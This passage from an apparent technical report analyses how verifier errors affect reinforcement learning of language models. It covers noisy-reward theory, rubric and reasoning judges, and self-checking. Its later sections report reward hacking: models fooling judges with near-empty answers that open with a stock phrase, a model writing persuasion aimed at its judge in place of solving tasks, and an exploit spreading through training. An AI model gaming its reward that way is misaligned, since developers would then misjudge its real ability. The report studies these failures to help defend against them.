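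The two sides disagree more about how to describe the results than about the results themselves. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that coverage can widen even if training only changes how often a model picks among methods it already has. For a developer, raising a pass rate from one in several thousand to 70% is as valuable as creating an ability from nothing. A single run can also widen coverage on some problems and narrow it on others. After training on mathematics and code, Qwen solved 12 programming problems that the base model had failed in all 1,024 attempts, but never solved 22 that the base model had solved. Coverage grows most clearly on tasks that the base model solves very rarely, where each success also takes the most compute to generate.

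## Whether more attempts can make up for a verifier that errs at random

A verifier that makes mistakes gives a noisy signal, and the usual remedy for noise is more data. If extra attempts can average out the mistakes, a developer can make up for poor checking with more computing power, and unreliable scoring adds to the cost of generation. Otherwise, more computing power can't substitute for a better verifier.

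Averaging works best on random errors. An error is random here if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is right, and errors on different attempts are effectively independent. When a software test sometimes fails on correct code because of a slow network connection, its errors are nearly random. Errors from a wrong answer key aren't, because the key produces the same mistake every time. Errors that a model learns to exploit are worse, since training makes them more frequent.

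Two rates describe a verifier with random errors. The false positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Youden's index, written J, combines them:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. One that accepts 70% of correct attempts and 70% of wrong ones has a J of 0, so its scores contain no information about correctness. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong attempts at a higher rate than correct ones.

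### How random errors change what a model learns

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect GRPO. In their simplest case, every attempt at a task is either right or wrong, and s is the pass rate. A correct attempt receives an average score of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong one receives an average score equal to the false positive rate. The difference between these averages is J.

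GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every score, which leaves the gap unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts a share q of all attempts, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the average advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J ÷ √(q(1 − q)). This gap can only move the model if both kinds of attempt turn up, which adds a factor of s(1 − s). The same adjustment to the weights also changes a probability less when it is already near 0 or 1, which adds the factor a second time. With a learning rate η, the pass rate changes at each step by about:

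η × J ÷ √(q(1 − q)) × [s(1 − s)]²

Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the pass rate rises or falls. If J is positive, the pass rate climbs towards 100%, however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, the pass rate has no tendency to move either way, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. The paper's title refers to the finding that, as long as J is positive, random errors affect how fast the model learns (its rate) but not where it ends up (its fate).

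The derivation assumes large groups, small steps and a starting pass rate that is neither 0 nor 1. Even under these assumptions, the slowdown depends on the pass rate. Rad and colleagues suggest that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one, but their own equation gives that figure only for some pass rates. If the verifier accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.5, training takes twice as many steps at a pass rate of 50% and more than six times as many at 2%.

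False negatives also slow the removal of the last errors. Without false negatives, the share of wrong attempts eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, but any false negatives at all slow this to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10, and the ratio between the two grows as the target gets stricter. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Under a perfect verifier, the standard deviation shrinks as failures become rare, which gives the last failures very large negative advantages. False negatives keep the scores varying, and most of the rejected attempts are then correct (about 71% with a pass rate of 98% and a false negative rate of 5%).

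The result that random errors don't change the final pass rate also depends on leaving out DeepSeek's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the pass rate settles where the effect of the scores balances the effect of the penalty. Random errors weaken the effect of the scores, so the pass rate settles lower, and further training doesn't raise it.

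### The price of an error in extra attempts

The same quantities give a rough exchange rate between errors and attempts. It is this report's own approximation for independent errors, not a result from Rad and colleagues:

attempts needed with errors ÷ attempts needed without ≈ q(1 − q) ÷ [J² s(1 − s)]

The right-hand side is one divided by the square of the correlation between an attempt's score and its correctness. The correlation is squared because averaging over four times as many attempts only halves the noise. The table applies the formula to three verifiers that all have a J of 0.9.

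| Pass rate | 5% errors of each kind | 10% false positives only | 10% false negatives only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 4.0 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 4.0 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 112 | 1.1 |

A verifier that is right 95% of the time is almost as good as a perfect one on a task of medium difficulty, but much worse on a hard one. At a pass rate of 2%, only 28% of the attempts it accepts are correct, because 5% of the wrong attempts is more than the total number of correct ones. False positives are most harmful on hard tasks and false negatives on easy ones, so which kind is worse depends on the task's difficulty.

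Random false positives can mislead GRPO on hard tasks. At a pass rate of 2%, 72% of 16-attempt groups contain no correct attempt, and under a perfect verifier these groups give no signal. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect attempts, it accepts at least one in 56% of those groups. When it accepts exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16. These mistaken updates largely cancel out over many groups, but only because random errors reward a different wrong attempt each time.

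The formula assumes that the developer wants the same progress with no more noise in the weights, which requires a lower learning rate as well as more attempts. At an unchanged learning rate, the number of steps rises only by the square root of the figures in the table, but the weights are noisier. The formula also leaves out group size and treats all wrong attempts alike, so it is better for comparing cases than for setting a budget.

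Even so, it shows when a better verifier is worth buying. At the illustrative price used earlier for long software tasks, 64 attempts cost $320. At a pass rate of 2%, 5% errors of each kind would raise that to about $1,280, so removing them would be worth up to $960 per task in each run. At a pass rate of 50%, 16 attempts for $80 may be enough, and the same errors would add about $19.

### Experiments with independent errors

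Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight attempts per problem. They scored each attempt with unit tests and flipped the result at random with fixed probabilities. The accuracies below are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each, measured on 594 other problems without flipping any results.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training | Change from the base model |
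| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes at a J of about zero, as the theory predicts. The model improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of its correct solutions. But the runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually matches clean training, and the researchers take no position on this. After two passes through the problems, the model trained with a verifier with a J of 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the one trained on clean rewards.

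At a J of 0.3, false positives hurt more than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their result about late decay, but that result suggests the opposite, since false negatives slow the final stage. The model was also far from that stage, with an accuracy of about 13%. The exchange rate gives a better explanation. By that rate, at the base model's pass rate of 12.8%, making up for 70% false positives would take 19 times as many attempts, while making up for 70% false negatives would take under 4 times as many.

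The formula is less accurate for the verifier with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives. It predicts that this verifier does as much harm as the one with 70% false negatives, yet the model gained nearly twice as much with it. Small groups may explain part of the difference. At a pass rate of 12.8%, the verifier with 70% false negatives rejects all eight attempts in 73% of groups, compared with 33% for a perfect verifier, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Pass rates also vary between problems, and most learning probably comes from problems of medium difficulty, where a high false negative rate does more harm.

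Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tried to measure directly how far extra compute can make up for a noisy verifier. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. They set the false positive and false negative rates to six values each, from 0 to 50%, and used group sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran each of the 108 combinations once per model, for a single pass through the problems. They conclude that extra compute can't close the gap that a noisy verifier causes, and that false negatives do more harm than false positives.

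The paper's appendix gives a different result when it varies the group size from 4 to 64, using verifiers with equal rates of both errors. For the larger model, 64 attempts with 30% errors of each kind beat 4 attempts with perfect scoring. For the smaller model, 64 attempts did so even with 40% errors. The noisy runs used 16 times as many attempts, and the exchange rate at a pass rate of 50% is about 6 for 30% errors and 25 for 40% errors, so the results are roughly in line with it. However, a group of four is a weak baseline because all four attempts often get the same score. The larger model's accuracy also levelled off with many attempts and few errors, which would give a noisy run a chance to catch up.

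Both findings can be true. At any given group size, a better verifier usually gives a better model, so the gap persists when both sides get more attempts. A developer who wants to know whether attempts can replace reliability needs the other comparison, in which only the noisy run gets more. The main analysis can't provide it. For the larger model, the researchers fitted this equation, where x is the false positive rate, y is the false negative rate and G is the group size:

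accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565x + 0.577y − 0.936x² − 1.052y² − 1.978xy + 0.0344 log₂ G

The equation has no term that combines the error rates with G, so it assumes that the gap between clean and noisy scoring is the same at every group size. It therefore can't be used as evidence that the gap is constant.

The equation also does not support the asymmetry that Mitsuhashi and colleagues claim, in which accuracy falls steadily with false negatives but benefits from a moderate rate of false positives. With false negatives alone, predicted accuracy also rises at first, by 7.9 points at a rate of 27%. With false positives alone, the peak gain is 8.5 points at a rate of 30%. The three squared and mixed terms come close to −(x + y)², so predicted accuracy depends almost entirely on the sum of the two error rates, and thus on J. The equation for the smaller model reverses the claimed asymmetry, since a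 50% rate of false positives alone lowers predicted accuracy by 14 points, while the same rate of false negatives alone lowers it by 10. This fits the pattern in the exchange-rate table, because a weaker model fails more often and gives the verifier more wrong attempts to accept.

The early rise doesn't prove that errors help. Accuracy collapses when both error rates are near 50%, and a simple curve fitted to that sharp drop may bulge upwards at low error rates. Chance also plays a part, because each setting was run only once.

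The experiment is a weak test of *Rate or Fate?* for two further reasons. First, Rad and colleagues' claim is about training for more steps, whereas the main comparison varied the number of attempts per step. In the theory, more attempts per step make each update less erratic but don't speed up average progress. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training score had levelled off, though they also found that noisy runs needed considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy. Second, they used a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the theory predicts a lasting gap under such a penalty.

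### Errors that attempts share

The most reassuring experiment used errors that were not independent. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. In their main series, they made a new random draw each time a problem came up and, with a fixed probability, reversed the test results for its whole group of 16 attempts. Runs without reversals averaged 0.890 on 90 other problems late in training. With 5% to 20% of groups reversed, the average stayed within 1 point of that, and with 30% it was 2 points lower. The best scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. The small losses are within the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

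Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild error. It flips the sign of every advantage, so with a 20% chance of reversal, the average update still points the right way at 60% of its normal strength. If every attempt in a group fails, reversal marks them all as passes, and GRPO learns nothing in either case. Errors that affect attempts separately can mark only some of those failures as passes, which trains the model towards a wrong answer.

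The researchers' comparison suggests that this matters. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups left the best score at 0.891, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Reversing single attempts lowered it to 0.864, and reversing single test results lowered it to 0.854. The last two figures come from only two runs each, but a second model, GLM4 9B, also scored higher when whole groups were reversed than when single attempts were. The main result, a tolerance for error rates of 20% or 30%, therefore shouldn't carry over to a verifier that misjudges attempts one by one.

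In the study by Plesner and colleagues, the model improved from 0.487 to 0.599 even at 50% errors, where J is zero. They had left a penalty for missing code blocks intact, so the model could still learn to format its answers. They also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but the experiment can't distinguish their effects because each kind of error affected a whole group at once. When only one kind occurred, every attempt in the group got the same score and the group gave no signal, whichever kind it was. The small benefits at some error rates don't establish that noise helps, as the researchers point out, although Mitsuhashi and colleagues cite the study in support of that idea.

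Unlike a random error, a wrong answer key affects every attempt at its task. The false negative rate for that task is 100%, so J is at best zero, and it is negative if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key. If 30% of the keys are wrong and the rest are perfect, the average J over all tasks is still about 0.7, but no number of extra attempts will teach the model the right answers to the tasks with wrong keys. Most of the faults that OpenAI and Epoch AI found in benchmarks also persist across attempts, so results about random errors do little to show that more attempts can make up for them.

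Some earlier research suggested that even such errors hardly matter. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems with supposedly 100% incorrect answers and came within 5% of the accuracy they got with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those "incorrect" answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were in a form that the checking software did not recognise. They used language models and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with answers they considered truly wrong.

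They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on clean and wrong answers. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower than the one trained on clean answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 10 points lower on AIME. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, which suggests that its apparent learning from wrong answers was largely learning the format. The wrong answers were the base model's own mistakes, so the model matched them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data. Training on random numbers as answers was worse and left the model 7 to 28 points below its starting score.

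A small amount of noise does too little harm to be called "destructive." The loss was about 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and about 10 points when all were. A developer with a few wrong answer keys can still train a useful model, though a somewhat worse one, mainly because the tasks with correct keys teach skills that carry over to the others.

Zhu and Kang found larger effects with errors that people had made. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a collection of questions that the model must translate into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. They then trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion weights on both the original and the corrected tasks. Models trained on the corrected tasks scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher on a separately corrected test. Training went through the tasks ten times with 16 attempts each time, so about 160 attempts per task did not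 overcome the errors. Zhu and Kang didn't vary the number of attempts, but more seem unlikely to have helped when the reference query itself was wrong.

### Whether an algorithm can correct the scores

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, it might be possible to correct the scores instead of the verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. Their "backward" correction replaces each score with:

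(score − false positive rate) ÷ J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so an accepted attempt scores 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A correct attempt passes 80% of the time, so its average score is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1. A wrong attempt passes 10% of the time and averages 0. The corrected scores are therefore right on average. The "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate. It weights accepted attempts by 0.2 and rejected ones by −0.8, and the researchers prove that the average update then points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier.

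Neither correction restores the lost information, so a developer would still need the extra attempts. Dividing by J enlarges the scores so that they are right on average, but it also enlarges their random variation.

The corrections have a more serious problem when used with GRPO. The backward and forward corrections both only shift the scores and multiply them by a positive number, and GRPO undoes this when it turns scores into advantages. If two attempts out of eight pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 with the raw scores or with either correction. As Cai and colleagues describe their default implementation, the corrections should therefore change almost nothing. Yet they report that both corrections recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise in four models. Something else must account for those gains, such as a detail of the code or differences between runs.

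Zhu and Kang found no such benefit in an independent test, in which they gave the forward correction the true error rates and trained with 50% wrong answers. The correction and four other algorithms meant to make training more stable all did about as well as plain GRPO, and scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. The errors in their training data were tied to particular tasks, which violates the correction's assumption, but errors in real answer keys violate it too.

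Error rates are still useful for deciding whether to start training, but they are easy to misread. Cai and colleagues cite a finding that over 38% of the answers a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. That is a share of rejected answers, whereas the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker accepts half of all answers and never accepts a wrong one, the false negative rate is about 28%. Cai and colleagues also cite false positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for language-model judges when an answer opens with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A model can learn to write such a phrase, so those errors won't stay random.

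Cai and colleagues counted verifier errors on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language-model verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, which they give as 16.2% and 33.6% of all 500 answers. J is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so however many answers were correct, the language-model verifier's J was at most 0.04, not the 0.5 or so that those percentages might suggest. If the model had solved 300 of the problems, J would have been −0.11. By the exchange rate, a J of 0.04 raises the number of attempts needed several hundredfold even at a pass rate of 50%. They did find that training on this kind of verifier alone worked less well than training on the rule-based checker.

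### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies runs clean and noisy training for long enough to compare their final accuracy. A decisive experiment would use tasks with exact answers, add verifier errors artificially, and continue every run until accuracy on held-out tasks levelled off. It would vary the number of steps and the number of attempts per step separately, repeat each setting several times, and omit the penalty for drifting from the reference model, at least in the main runs.

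The choice of errors matters as much as the length of the runs. One group of runs would have 20% false positives and 20% false negatives, drawn afresh for every attempt. A second group would have only false positives, at 40%, and a third only false negatives, at 40%, so all three would have a J of 0.6. A fourth would have wrong answer keys that stay the same across attempts, on enough tasks to give the same average J. The researchers would report results separately for tasks that started out easy and hard because, according to the exchange rate, false positives should do the most harm on hard tasks and false negatives on easy ones.

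Such an experiment is computationally feasible. A run by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 GPU-hours. Thirty runs ten times as long would take about 19,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of what Khatri and colleagues used for their longest run.

The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted can be used to judge whether more attempts make up for a noisy verifier. They can if a noisy run approaches the same ceiling as a clean one but reaches the midpoint later, but not if its ceiling is lower. The theory predicts that errors drawn afresh delay learning without lowering the ceiling. For fixed wrong answer keys, the experiments so far suggest that a lower ceiling is more likely.

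## Checking work that has no answer key, and how models exploit weak verifiers

The experiments on random errors deliberately added errors to a sound verifier. Medical advice, legal analysis and most writing have no sound verifier, so developers have to build a substitute. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sorts verifiers by what they compare an attempt with. Some use a reference answer, while newer ones use a list of criteria or the model's other attempts. These substitutes vary widely in cost, and a model can learn to exploit the errors of most of them.

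### Comparing an attempt with a reference answer

The closest substitute for an answer key is a written reference answer. A second model, the judge, reads the question, the reference answer and the attempt, then outputs yes or no depending on whether the attempt matches the reference. This works for answers that no simple rule could check, such as a sentence explaining the cause of a reaction.

It is also cheap. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a price of $0.15 per million tokens read for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that many of these studies use as a judge. At that price, a check that reads 1,000 tokens and writes one word costs about $0.00015. Judging 5.3 million attempts, as many as the R1-Zero run made, would cost about $800.

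Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered the weakness when a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The model's attempts had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, with a stock opening and no solution, but the judge, an open model with 72 billion weights, kept accepting them. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content. On one set of general questions, the 72-billion-weight judge accepted these responses 51% of the time on average, compared with 9% for its 7-billion-weight sibling, 10% for GPT-4o and under 1% for Claude 4. The larger sibling was therefore no safer than the smaller one, and asking judges to reason first or to vote didn't reliably help.

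To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty responses and agreed with people as well as before. On a second set of questions, though, the larger of the two judges still accepted some empty responses up to 5% of the time. Both the added examples and the test responses were nearly empty, so the test gives little evidence of how these judges would handle a fluent but wrong solution.

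### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. The judge decides which criteria an attempt meets, and the score is their share of the total weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. In one version of their method, an essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and one for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

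A rubric with two essential criteria and one of each other kind has a total of 3.9 points. An attempt that misses one essential criterion scores 2.9 ÷ 3.9, or 0.74. An attempt that meets both essential criteria but misses the important and optional ones also scores 0.74. GRPO would reinforce the two equally, even if the first omits the diagnosis and the second omits some background. This may be why the version that worked best overall has the judge read the rubric and then give a single score from 1 to 10.

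Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| How the judge scored attempts in training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Overall impression only | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that had not seen a reference answer | 32.0% |
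| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that had seen a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer seems to matter more than the rubric. Without one, a rubric did no better than direct comparison, since a gap of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is negligible. Much of the useful information came from whoever wrote the reference, so writing it is part of the work of creating the task. In the paper's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini scored both the training attempts and the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. However, on a multiple-choice test, where the judge's preferences have little influence, a model trained with science rubrics did up to 7% better than one trained on overall impressions.

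A developer can also use computing power to produce the reference. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the model writes its own reference answer and then a rubric based on it. These rubrics worked about as well as rubrics written by physicians for two of the three models tested.

Scoring with a rubric costs more than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose the judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 for each attempt. At the prices in *Rubric Dropout*, each score would cost $0.00075 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.0165 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. For 5.3 million attempts, the total would be about $4,000 or $87,000. The whole R1-Zero run cost $202,000, so the cheap judge would add 2% and the strong one 43%. Yang and colleagues therefore trained against the cheap judge and used the strong one only for periodic tests.

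Rubrics also leave things out, which no judge can fix. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions, using a strong judge to score its answers against a rubric. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise.

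The likely cause is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain. Listing everything an answer should avoid is much harder. During training, the share of "should contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. A more accurate judge would only have applied the same lopsided rubric more faithfully. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair rubrics before training starts, which again adds to the cost of making tasks.

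### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of doing so. The study used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. The judges below have 8 billion weights. An agreement of 100 means a perfect match with the standard, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

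| Reasoning effort | Tokens per check | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Each step up takes almost five times as many tokens, and the second brings about half as much improvement as the first. A developer can therefore make the judge more reliable by using more computing power, but with diminishing returns. Because the judge writes its reasoning token by token on the same kind of chips as the model in training, checking adds to the generation cost. In the study's standard setup, four machines ran the training and four more ran the judges. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 7,700 GPU-hours, half of them for judging.

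How much this adds depends on the length of the attempt. The next table gives the judge's tokens as a share of the attempt's tokens. This share approximates the added compute if the judge is as large as the model being trained.

| Length of attempt | Judge writes 40 tokens | Judge writes 1,000 | Judge writes 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 tokens | 2% | 50% | 400% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.4% | 10% | 80% |
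| 84,000 tokens | 0.05% | 1.2% | 10% |

The judge must also read the attempt. A chip reads tokens faster than it writes them, but reading 84,000 of them is still a lot of work. Scoring is most likely to take up most of the compute when the attempts are short answers to open questions. Long software attempts take so much compute to generate that even a slow judge adds little, unless it has to rerun the work to check it.

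Comparing attempts in pairs instead of scoring each separately takes even more compute, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. When Liu and colleagues used groups of eight, training took roughly six times as long.

The 8,000-token column is realistic for mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports averages of about 3,700 to 8,400 tokens to check one written proof. Longer checks weren't better. With one set of instructions, a judge used 8,389 tokens per proof, and only a third of the proofs it accepted were correct. A larger judge with a rubric used 4,609 tokens, and 82% of the proofs it accepted were correct, though it also rejected a fifth of the correct proofs.

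The reasoning judges' failure was more worrying because it was harder to detect. When Liu and colleagues trained models against judges that didn't reason, the training scores rose while the standard's scores eventually fell, which exposed the exploitation. With high-effort reasoning judges, the standard's scores rose too. The researchers read about 100 attempts by one model trained this way and found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text to persuade the judge. They added rules to the standard's instructions to catch this, but the rules didn't work. The model had only 8 billion weights, yet it scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5.

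Judges with high agreement on ordinary attempts could still be exploited. A judge that used rubrics but didn't reason had an agreement of 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge, and models exploited it in the usual way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where some verifiers that classified answers more accurately were easier to exploit during training. One plausible reason the standard missed the exploitation is that the judges had learned by imitating its reasoning, so they may have picked up its blind spots too. If so, a developer needs a check unrelated to the judge used in training.

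### Models that check their own work

If a model could reliably recognise its own mistakes, a developer would need no separate judge. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to check solutions with little extra computing. It uses the labels that reinforcement learning already produces to teach the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct. The probability of "yes" serves as the score, so each check takes a single token. When the model used these scores to choose among many solutions to a new problem, it needed 8 to 32 times less computing than the same model without this training.

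But the labels came from an answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used labels from an answer key in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained some models only to solve problems and others only to judge their own solutions, then had all of them judge another model's solutions.

| Weights | Accuracy as judge before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
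| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The researchers' conclusion that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to check holds for the two smaller models, but the largest improved at checking almost as much from training to solve as from training as a judge. Training only as a judge also improved problem-solving about as much as training to solve did. The largest model's accuracy over six mathematics tests was 38.4% after training as a judge and 38.9% after training to solve, and its solutions were about a quarter as long after training as a judge. Training a model to check can therefore be useful even where its checking doesn't replace the answer key.

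Self-checking is least useful when a model tends to accept its own wrong answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and measured how much accuracy would rise if a model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time might accept 95% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The accepted answers would then include 57% of all answers that are correct and 28% that are wrong, so 67% of accepted answers would be correct, a gain of 7 points. With a checker that accepted the same share of correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, the gain would be 18 points.

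In the tests, self-checking brought the smallest gains, and models from a different family were the best checkers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They already checked their work as they went, in 96% of outputs for one family, so the remaining errors were presumably ones they couldn't detect. Rewarding a model for answers it approves would reinforce those errors.

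### Formal proof

Persuasive writing can't fool a program that checks proofs in Lean, and the check takes little computing power. But translating written proofs into Lean takes expert-level effort, according to *LeanPRM* (2026).

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A specialist who needed a week to check each manuscript would take about 14 years to check them all. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, the specialist doesn't have to check the proof itself, but still has to judge whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what the manuscript claims. The release is direct evidence of how well formal proof scales as a check on finished work, but only indirect evidence of its value in training.

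Most proofs still exist only in prose, and two projects try to train models to judge them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) had experts score sample proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for fatal errors, then trained a verifier to match those scores. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to produce the labels. It translates written proofs into Lean, runs the checker, and keeps only the failures caused by mathematical errors. The resulting judge beat one trained on an older set of step-by-step labels on four of five tests, including by 9.4 points on a set of Olympiad-level proofs. Because it reads prose directly, it needs Lean only for training, but it is still a model and can be wrong.

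### Why exploits spread

Random errors largely cancel out over many attempts, but an exploit is a repeatable way to pass without doing the task, and each success makes the model more likely to use it again. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Unlike noise, a bias such as a preference for long answers doesn't average out, so a model can raise its score by exploiting it while its true quality stays the same or falls.

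Suppose a model has two strategies for a task. In 99% of attempts it works honestly and succeeds 40% of the time. In the other 1% it uses an exploit that always passes the verifier without doing the task. The verifier makes no other mistakes. Correct answers and exploits both score 1, but honest work averages only 0.4, so training shifts the model towards the exploit. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds that the model uses the exploit by 1.05, while honest work keeps its 40% success rate.

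| Training step | Attempts that use the exploit | Average score | Tasks truly solved | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 40% | 0.98 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.46 | 36% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 57% | 0.74 | 17% | 0.31 |
| 150 | 94% | 0.96 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 200 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.2% | 0.003 |

The verifier never changes, but its J falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero because the model increasingly produces the one kind of wrong attempt that the verifier accepts. A developer who measured the verifier's error rates before training would have found almost nothing wrong. J also stays above zero throughout, which would mean a rising pass rate if the errors were random. That result doesn't apply here because it assumes every wrong attempt is equally likely to pass.

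In this example, more compute makes the model worse. It solves 36% of the tasks at step 50, but by step 200 it solves almost none while getting a near-perfect score. Larger runs are also more likely to find an exploit. If a model finds an exploit once in every 10,000 attempts, a run the size of R1-Zero's would find it about 530 times.

In a real run, honest work improves too. If it reached a 100% success rate before the exploit spread, the two would score the same and training would favour neither. On a hard task, honest work improves slowly, and even an unreliable exploit can win if it passes more often than honest work does. The repaired judge that still accepted up to 5% of some empty responses would be safe on a task that a model solves half the time, but not on one that it solves 2% of the time.

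### Measurements of exploitation during training

Researchers first measured this pattern with reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models to score well on one reward model and used the score from a stronger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The gold score rose and then fell as training continued.

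Yang and colleagues found the same with rubrics. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on medical questions and, every 20 steps, had both the training judge and a stronger judge grade it on a different test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The last 360 of the 600 steps made the model worse. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If one judge were simply harsher than the other, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while the other's rose. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the model's style changed, though the criteria on which the judges disagreed suggested that the answers were formulaic.

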